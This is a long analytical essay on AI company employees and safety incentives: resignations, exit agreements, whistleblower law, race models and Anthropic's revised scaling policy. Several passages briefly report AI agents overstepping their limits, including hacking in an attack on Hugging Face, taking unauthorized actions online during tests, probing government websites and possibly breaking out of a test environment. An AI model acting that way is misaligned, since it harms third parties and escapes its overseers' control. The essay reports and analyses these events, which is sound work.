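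A more suspicious interpretation is that the companies redirected their employees' worry toward the US government. The statement didn't oblige any company to change its plans, so their leaders could sign it without giving anything up. OpenAI also influenced its wording. The statement left out steps that a company could take on its own. Jason Wolfe, who signed it at OpenAI, wrote separately that the public needs to know more about how companies train their most advanced models and use them internally. A company could publish much of that information immediately. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies spend far too little on safety research and would benefit commercially from spending more.

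Both interpretations can be true. The fear seems real for many of those who signed, including some executives, but a sincere executive may still prefer a request to the government over a demand on the company. The better test is whether the companies support specific rules that would cost them money or delay their models. Their endorsement of Illinois's audit law counts only slightly in their favor, because audits cost far less than a long delay.

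The statement put little pressure on employers because it contained no demand and no threat. Its signatories were acting as Belfield's community of experts, who tend to have most influence early, before officials have settled their policy. The statement may still be useful to employees later, because an executive who signed it will find it hard to tell them that a way to slow down is unnecessary. The executive can still say the tools don't exist yet.

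## Resignations, whistleblowing and employee shares

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 kept their jobs. Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A public resignation can attract more attention than a letter, but it removes someone who cares about the danger from the company creating it. Resigning can also be expensive, because AI researchers earn much of their pay in shares they must work for years to keep.

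### Voice and exit

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about how people respond when an organization gets worse, including by leaving ("exit") or complaining ("voice"). Those who complain tell its managers more about what went wrong than those who leave. The threat of exit strengthens voice, but Hirschman saw that exit itself can weaken it. When public schools decline, the parents who care most about education, and who would have fought hardest to improve the schools, are the first to move their children to private ones.

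When someone resigns from an AI company, the company loses a skilled worker, the public may learn something, and the mix of opinions among the remaining staff changes. Suppose eight members of a 20-person team would object to a reckless plan. If five of them quit and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, the share of objectors falls from 40% to 15%.

The effect of losing an employee's skills depends on their job. A company may slow down a little if it loses someone who makes its models more capable, but losing a safety tester may leave it working just as fast while detecting fewer dangers.

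Hirschman also pointed out that people can't always escape an organization's effects by leaving it. Parents who choose a private school still live in a society that the public schools help to shape, and a researcher who quits an AI company could still die in a disaster it caused. This gives worried people a reason to stay and try to prevent the worst. Hirschman warned that this reason seems stronger to them as the organization gets worse, so they may never leave. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government.

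Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that some candidates name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

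### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Sutskever and Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike complained that the team had too little computing power and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team had already lost several members, including two OpenAI had fired that April over an alleged leak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, told Fortune in August that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 people to 16. That is a critic's estimate, but nobody disputes that many senior people left.

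Those who left mostly stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over some of Leike's work, joined it that August. Sutskever started his own company. But the people who remained at OpenAI lost their most powerful allies and, with the team dissolved, a place to organize.

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee 11 days after Leike's criticism. Altman was a member until September, when Kolter became its chair. The resignations may well have prompted the committee, though OpenAI had also just begun training a new frontier model, which was reason enough to review its safeguards. The committee later gained the power to halt a release, so if the resignations did prompt it, they achieved a good deal.

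### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. It had been threatening to take back all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already worked long enough to keep, if they refused to sign or broke the promise. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed.

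OpenAI also had leverage over former employees because its equity didn't trade on any exchange. They could usually cash out only through sales that the company organized, and the company could exclude them.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel vested equity.

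In this case, exposure clearly caused the change. OpenAI had used these agreements for years and dropped them within days of their exposure. Altman's point that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity is weak, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that keeps everyone quiet. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism, and said that it would not enforce those terms against people who raised safety concerns.

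In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, six of them anonymously. They asked companies to end clauses that forbid criticism and to create an anonymous way to report dangers to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed. These changes would make it less risky for employees to speak up, so fewer would have to resign.

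In April 2025, 12 former employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to argue against ending the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. Under the old agreements, they could have lost their equity for doing so.

### Three resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other crises. Sharma, who planned to study poetry, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of anything specific.

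Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. Her objection was much more specific than Sharma's, but it concerned harm to users rather than catastrophe. OpenAI went ahead with the test, and Anthropic announced no policy change in response to Sharma.

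Coxon's posts on September 8 reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post written five days after the resignation, put the views at 169 million, compared with 6 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing toward AI that improves itself. He thought Anthropic understood the danger but believed it had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He said executives expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press, and suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

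Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, offered little evidence of misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, though he expected that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. The public mainly learned what people inside the company believed.

That information was more convincing because current employees confirmed it. Hubinger gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction and wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Nolan reported that Marks said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both supported Coxon without leaving, so Anthropic kept two safety leaders willing to contradict its more reassuring public statements.

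paddo thinks the replies from colleagues explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Leike. They must have helped, but the launch was also well prepared. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared it within a quarter of an hour. The attack on Hugging Face that summer had also given the public a reason to listen.

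### What changed after Coxon left

OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced their training pauses before Coxon resigned, so the pauses can't have been a response to his resignation. Nolan connects the pauses to the agents' hacking and to growing worry among staff, including the July statement. The pauses didn't stop all work on new models. On the day Coxon quit, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a much more powerful model on August 28.

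Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But in the essay he wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, which conflicted with Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban. He also promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman replied on X that OpenAI would do the same, and that pacing had been a main topic at the company for weeks.

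Coxon may have affected when Amodei spoke, but what he said probably came more from the discussions behind "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei had signed in July. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning the race. paddo dismissed Amodei's agreement with Coxon as requiring no sacrifice and changing nothing. This is too harsh if the evaluators get real access, because the public would then depend less on employees who are willing to give up their jobs. By December, Amodei was proposing that Congress require such access.

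Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, although paddo says he was already drafting one. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their existing bill for a federal program to evaluate AI systems. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings from AI employees had revived several such proposals, but Hawley and Blumenthal cited the agents' hacking in their letter. Coxon seems to have drawn more attention to existing bills without getting any passed.

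AI legislation still faced obstacles. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Senators said none of three AI bills would advance, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quoted the investor Azeem Azhar's prediction about Anthropic's listing, that an honest company would have to include the risk of extinction in its prospectus. Anthropic did so seven weeks after Coxon left, but securities law requires companies to disclose major risks anyway.

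### What speaking out costs a researcher

Companies often grant shares that vest over four years, so an employee who leaves early gives up any that haven't vested. Suppose a researcher has $10 million of unvested shares and $5 million of vested shares. A rival would offer the researcher $6 million in new shares, but might withdraw the offer if the researcher criticized their employer in public. This example leaves out salary and changes in share prices.

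| What the researcher does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Leaves quietly and joins the rival | $4 million |
| Leaves and criticizes the company, and the rival withdraws its offer | $10 million |
| Does the same under OpenAI's old exit terms | Up to $15 million |
| Stays and criticizes the company, with a 20% chance of dismissal and no offer from the rival | $2 million on average |

Leaving costs the employee $4 million, and criticizing the company adds $6 million to that loss, or up to $11 million under OpenAI's old terms. Criticizing the company while still working there costs the least, if the employer usually tolerates it. This helps explain why Hubinger and Marks could support Coxon without leaving as he did.

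The researcher also faces an externality. Suppose the warning lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by one in a million. The expected benefit to everyone else is $20 million, but the researcher alone bears the $10 million loss from leaving and speaking out. The researcher then needs an α of 50% to go ahead. If the warning lowers the chance by one in 100,000, an α of 5% is enough. Researchers rarely know which figure is more accurate, and those who expect to be ignored have little reason to speak out.

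Employees who wait lose less money by speaking out. A year later, a quarter of the shares would have vested, and an employee who left and criticized the company would lose $7.5 million. But companies often grant new shares every year, so employees always have a reason to wait longer. A rising share price also gives them a reason to wait. After Anthropic's 25-fold rise, an unvested grant worth $400,000 in early 2025 could have grown to nearly $10 million by the listing.

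Coxon quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which could profit from damage to a competitor, but he had criticized OpenAI just as publicly, and the ban he suggested would hurt both companies. His finances give more reason to believe that he was sincere than to doubt it, but they are not evidence of whether he is right.

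### Staff who can sell

Employees who have already sold some of their shares can more easily risk resigning or speaking out, because the fourth $10 million matters less to most people than the first. When Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, its staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, as Dina (2026) reported in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*. A researcher with $10 million of vested shares could have sold about $1 million worth, before tax. That is enough to live on for several years without a job, or to pay a few people to investigate AI companies.

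The listing also makes OpenAI's old method harder to copy. Once the restrictions on sales end, former employees of a listed company can sell their vested shares through a broker, so the company can't exclude its critics from a sale. OpenAI's staff can't yet do this because its shares are not publicly traded.

Some of the new money will probably go to critics. Effective altruists, who were common among Anthropic's early employees, have long funded AI safety groups. But a group that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares may hesitate to support a rule that would lower the shares' price.

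The same applies to employees. After selling $1 million of shares on the first day, the researcher still has $9 million in vested shares and a reason to want the share price to stay high. One person's criticism seldom moves the share price of a company that size. If it did, every colleague would lose money too, and even a researcher who had sold everything might not want to be blamed for that.

Anthropic seems to have worried about how its wealth was affecting recruitment. In August 2026 Mills reported that the company was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock became worthless, and that Amodei feared people were joining for the wrong reasons. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, described this as a concern that AI workers were putting money before the mission. The interview question probably has limited value, since candidates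 can guess the right answer.

### What whistleblower law covers

Employees who can't afford to resign may still be able to report a danger without losing their jobs. In the United States, whistleblower laws for private companies mostly protect people who report specific kinds of lawbreaking. State laws vary, and New York's, for example, also protects people who report some dangers to the public that involve no lawbreaking.

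California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report a reasonable belief that their company has broken the law's transparency rules or poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The protections cover reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not statements to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

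These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive fully covers breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. They can report a breach to the company or the authorities, and in some cases to the public, such as when danger is imminent. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, ignoring a serious danger could be a breach. But most frontier researchers work in the United States, where the directive would be hard to use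 against an American employer.

The strongest American proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had protection under this standard for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly identical protections, extended to contractors. Congress was still debating the defense bill in early December.

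Company hotlines can cover anything a company chooses. In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic's RSP set up an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Such a channel works well when managers don't know about a problem, but it is much less useful when they know and have decided to go ahead.

| Protection | Who can use it | Does it cover danger that breaks no law? |
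|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Workers in a broad sense, including former staff | Mostly not, though the duty to reduce systemic risk is broad |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | AI employees, and contractors in the defense bill version | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
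| Company hotlines | Whoever the company allows | If the company wants it to |

### Dangerous but legal conduct

The gap matters because few laws limit how dangerous an AI model may be. Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face as an example. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had seen that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government agency before the attack.

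Proving retaliation is also difficult. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk raising concerns themselves.

Anthropic's listing also gave its staff the federal protection for employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. A $100 million penalty could earn an informant at least $10 million, as much as the researcher in the example would lose by leaving and criticizing the company. An employee who knew that Anthropic had lied to investors about its safety tests could report the lie under these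 rules. But Anthropic has already warned investors that its models could cause a catastrophe, and a company doesn't commit fraud by taking a risk it has disclosed.

Even Grassley's bill might not have protected Coxon if he had stayed at Anthropic and made the same complaint to a federal agency. He described a substantial danger, but he hadn't seen the company skip a test or hide a result. He objected to the race itself, and a court might not find his complaint specific enough.

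## What competition does to safety motives

The decision rule used so far leaves out the race that Coxon objected to. When a company has rivals, it must care far more about others before it will pay for the same safety measure, and in some cases caring about others gives it a reason to hurry.

### The example with a rival

These figures are again illustrative. The earlier $2 billion measure cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1.5 billion to the company and $18.5 billion to everyone else. The company therefore buys it if α is above 2.7%.

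Now suppose the measure also delays a release, and the delay shifts $10 billion of value to a rival. The company's cost rises to $12 billion. The rival's owners are among the "others", so their gain counts at weight α, and the company buys the measure if

12 < 1.5 + α(18.5 + 10)

This requires an α above 10.5/28.5, or about 37%. The measure's net benefit to society is unchanged, because the $10 billion is only transferred.

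The rival may also rush to take advantage of its opportunity. If rushing cancels three-quarters of the safety gain, the measure is worth only $0.375 billion to the company and $4.625 billion to others. The required α is then 11.625/14.625, or about 79%.

A company's concern about a disaster can even lead it to reject a safety measure that would slow it down. Suppose the delay raises the rival's chance of leading the race by 10 percentage points, and a disaster is 1 point more likely if the rival leads. The delay then adds 10% of 1 point, or 0.1 points, to the risk, which cancels the reduction the measure was supposed to bring.

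| What the delay does | Net cut in risk | α needed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 points | 2.7% |
| Shifts $10 billion to a rival | 0.1 points | 37% |
| Shifts $10 billion, and the rival's haste cancels three-quarters of the gain | 0.025 points | 79% |
| Shifts $10 billion, and a riskier rival is likelier to lead | None | No α is high enough |

If the rival's lead added 2 points of risk instead of 1, delaying would make a disaster more likely overall, and companies that cared more about strangers would be more firmly opposed to delaying.

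That conclusion depends on the company's opinion of its rival. Two equally careful companies can each believe that the other is more dangerous, and both will then skip the measure. If each measure would have cut the risk by 0.1 points, these two mistaken opinions lose the public $40 billion of expected benefit. AI companies will find this mistake hard to avoid, because several have founders who distrusted the existing leaders.

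### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

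In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, except that skill is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to μ. With n teams, each chooses

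s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

When every team knows everyone's skill, the leader takes only as much care as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, e. A team that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1. On average, this knowledge raises the risk of disaster. Two fully hostile teams with a μ of 1 face a 67% chance of disaster when they know each other's skill, compared with 50% when they know nothing.

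Every team in this model already wants to avoid a disaster, so making the teams fear one more wouldn't necessarily make them more careful, but reducing their enmity, or how much they mind losing to each other, would. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful project that was about to succeed amounts to an enmity of nearly zero. Amodei's enmity toward some competitors is high. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He may be right about those states, but in the model this attitude leads to fewer precautions.

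The percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, one team wins and each team chooses its safety level only once, whereas real companies overtake each other repeatedly and can change course after an accident. The model also leaves out customers, regulators and agreements between teams. Learning how skilled rivals are is harmful in the model, but learning that a rival is being careful could have the opposite effect.

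### Market selection

Competition can also weaken safety motives without changing anyone's mind. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that companies survive by making a profit, whatever their aims. A company whose principles reduce its profits therefore tends to shrink or lose its independence while others grow.

Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to prejudice in 1957. An employer who refuses to hire capable people from a group he dislikes pays more for labor, so competitors without the prejudice can undercut him. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan found evidence for this in American banking. After states let banks compete more freely, men's wages in the industry fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%, which suggests that protected banks had shared their extra profits mostly with men. More women also became managers.

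Competition works against good motives in the same way that it removed this bad one. Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) gives the example of child labor. If one factory cuts its costs by hiring children, a rival that refuses may have to do the same or close. Shleifer added that competition also makes societies richer over time, and richer people can better afford to act on their principles.

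In a fast-growing industry, a modest disadvantage soon compounds. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size. The careless one triples every year, while the careful one multiplies its size by only 2.5 each year because it spends more on safety. After three years, the careful company's share of their combined size has fallen from 50% to 37%, even though its leaders care about safety as much as they did at the start.

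A company that earns much more than it needs can spend some of the surplus on costly principles. Anthropic's freedom to do this comes partly from investors' money rather than profits. Its investors can't outvote the founders, and it kept about $117 billion from its listing. But Karpf noted that it had managed only two profitable quarters in a row by September 2026. It has also promised suppliers far more than it raised. Competition may also favor a mission that covers its own cost by attracting staff, so the motives most at risk are those that call for long delays.

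### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can try to resist this pressure by deciding in advance how cautious to be. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as a public promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

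The promise always had an exception for rivals, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then urge the US government to act.

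Anthropic never used the exception. It replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, but the rewrite had been under way for some time and didn't concern military use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, for instance. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to keep most state-backed attackers from stealing a model, and says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation alone.

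In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more openness. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it can miss without breaking the policy, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models pose similar risks, it must explain the comparison, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' actions affect what Anthropic must do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could double the pace of AI progress.

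| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

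None of these covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or won't show that it is careful. Anthropic also admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. When Anthropic lacks information about rivals, the new policy leaves it free to proceed, whereas the old one kept it bound by its safeguards.

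### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the federal government had little interest in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which says that nobody can yet protect a model against the most capable states.

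Anthropic argued that if it stopped and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument appears in the fourth row of the earlier table.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at length. He thought the old policy had worked well where its goals were ambitious but achievable. Many teams had to cooperate to make Claude refuse to help with biological weapons even when users tried to trick it, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have managed this without something like the RSP. But meeting the goals for later models would probably have required pausing for years. That gave staff a reason to understate a model's danger, because admitting it would have forced the company to stop.

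Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look deluded and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He denied that the industry was in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would prefer a joint slowdown, because he thought some companies just behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He accepted that pausing alone might be right in some circumstances, but he didn't trust anyone to define them in advance. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, so he had a large financial interest in Anthropic's growth, though this doesn't make his argument about incentives wrong.

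Critics replied that Anthropic had presented the promise as binding. One wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied to keep him from steering toward the Sirens. The critic had asked them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic wouldn't advance AI capabilities, and they offered the RSP as the firmer commitment. Evan Hubinger had also published a 2023 essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He answered in 2026 that he had been describing what the policy said, and that his hopes for such policies had always depended on their becoming law.

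Karnofsky said he couldn't recall hearing such assurances, but he wished the original policy hadn't given so strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. The accounts of private conversations are hard to check, but the company's published wording is enough to explain why people believed the promise. Few of them would have given much weight to an exception in a footnote.

Another critic objected that a careful developer stops being careful if it matches a careless one's speed to stay ahead of it. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. But they pointed out that the old promise had made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to the company's reputation. If the company instead admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and then justifies the release, it will cause much less of a scandal.

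### Later versions and a crossed threshold

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. According to its RSP page (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1, from April, states clearly that the company may still pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, later that month, lets the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A May update changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix on competitors.

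Anthropic has met at least some of its new goals. It had planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that was better than hundreds of outside testers at finding weaknesses in its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished the system in October.

In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI research, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had reached the threshold, though it wasn't certain.

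People at Anthropic had generally understood the old policy to require either protection against state-backed thieves at this point or a pause. Under the new policy, the company must delay only if it is clearly ahead or if its competitors have all shown that they are safe. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could reasonably decide that it has no significant lead.

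### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

Other companies had written exceptions based on competitors' actions before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep stronger protections than the rival's.

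Google DeepMind went further that February. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others do. Anthropic's 2026 policy is closer to Google's position than to Anthropic's own 2023 promise.

Under such clauses, one careless company can lead all the others to loosen their standards. OpenAI's clause limits the damage most, at least on paper, because it bars the company from lowering its standards all the way to a rival's level. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the clause's conditions.

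### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their model training in 2026. Axios reported in July that, according to Altman, the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Within weeks, on August 28, OpenAI began training a much more powerful model. Anthropic then paused some of its training after its own agents took unauthorized actions online during tests. Later in September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after finding that its agents had probed government websites.

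These pauses show that a company can stop for a while without collapsing, but they are weak evidence that it cares about strangers. Agents that break into other people's computers expose their maker to lawsuits and angry officials, so even a purely selfish company would want to find out what went wrong. Both companies kept selling their existing models during the pauses.

On November 30 Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, which had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no security incident had prompted this delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

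The delay covers only the next model, and Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Reassigning them slows capability research and is harder to reverse than a release delay.

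Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. At the offer-price valuation, that is a gain of roughly $105 billion, while the extended example assumed that a delay would cost the company $10 billion. Investors may have liked the caution, or taken it as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful. There were also rumors that weekend, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, that its AI had found ways to defeat encryption. One morning's trading can't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that a short delay doesn't have to frighten shareholders.

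The November delay is stronger evidence of a safety motive than the earlier pauses because Anthropic chose it without an incident to respond to. Better protection for the weights also serves the company's own interests, however, since they are its most valuable property. The delay came nine months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Leaders who want to wait can do so without such a promise, but nothing obliges them or their successors to do it again.

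### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". One company shows that a precaution is commercially viable and recruits people who value it, and its rivals then copy the precaution to keep up. Published safety research and pressure from customers and the press can spread in the same way.

Amodei's best example is safety frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have published one since Anthropic did, and California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in their rules. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons. Amodei says that OpenAI promised to match the access Anthropic gives independent evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

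Governments are partly responsible for the frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish one, and several of the 11 did so only afterward. Most of the practices that spread were also fairly cheap to adopt. A rival copies a precaution if the benefit to its hiring and reputation exceeds the cost. That is plausible for a published document or a filter, but much less plausible for a six-month delay.

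Companies can also copy a competitor that weakens its safety commitments. Williams and Freund worried that others would cite Anthropic's rewrite as a reason to weaken their own promises without adding anything like its Risk Reports.

Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the added influence doesn't justify the acceleration, especially as Amodei accepts that a company in second place can also set an example. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own more capable successors.

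Other companies have copied some of Anthropic's safeguards, but competition from Anthropic may also have made them move faster. Anthropic has reduced risk overall only if those safeguards reduce it by more than the extra speed adds. This is hard to tell, because nobody knows how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

### Promises that depend on everyone else

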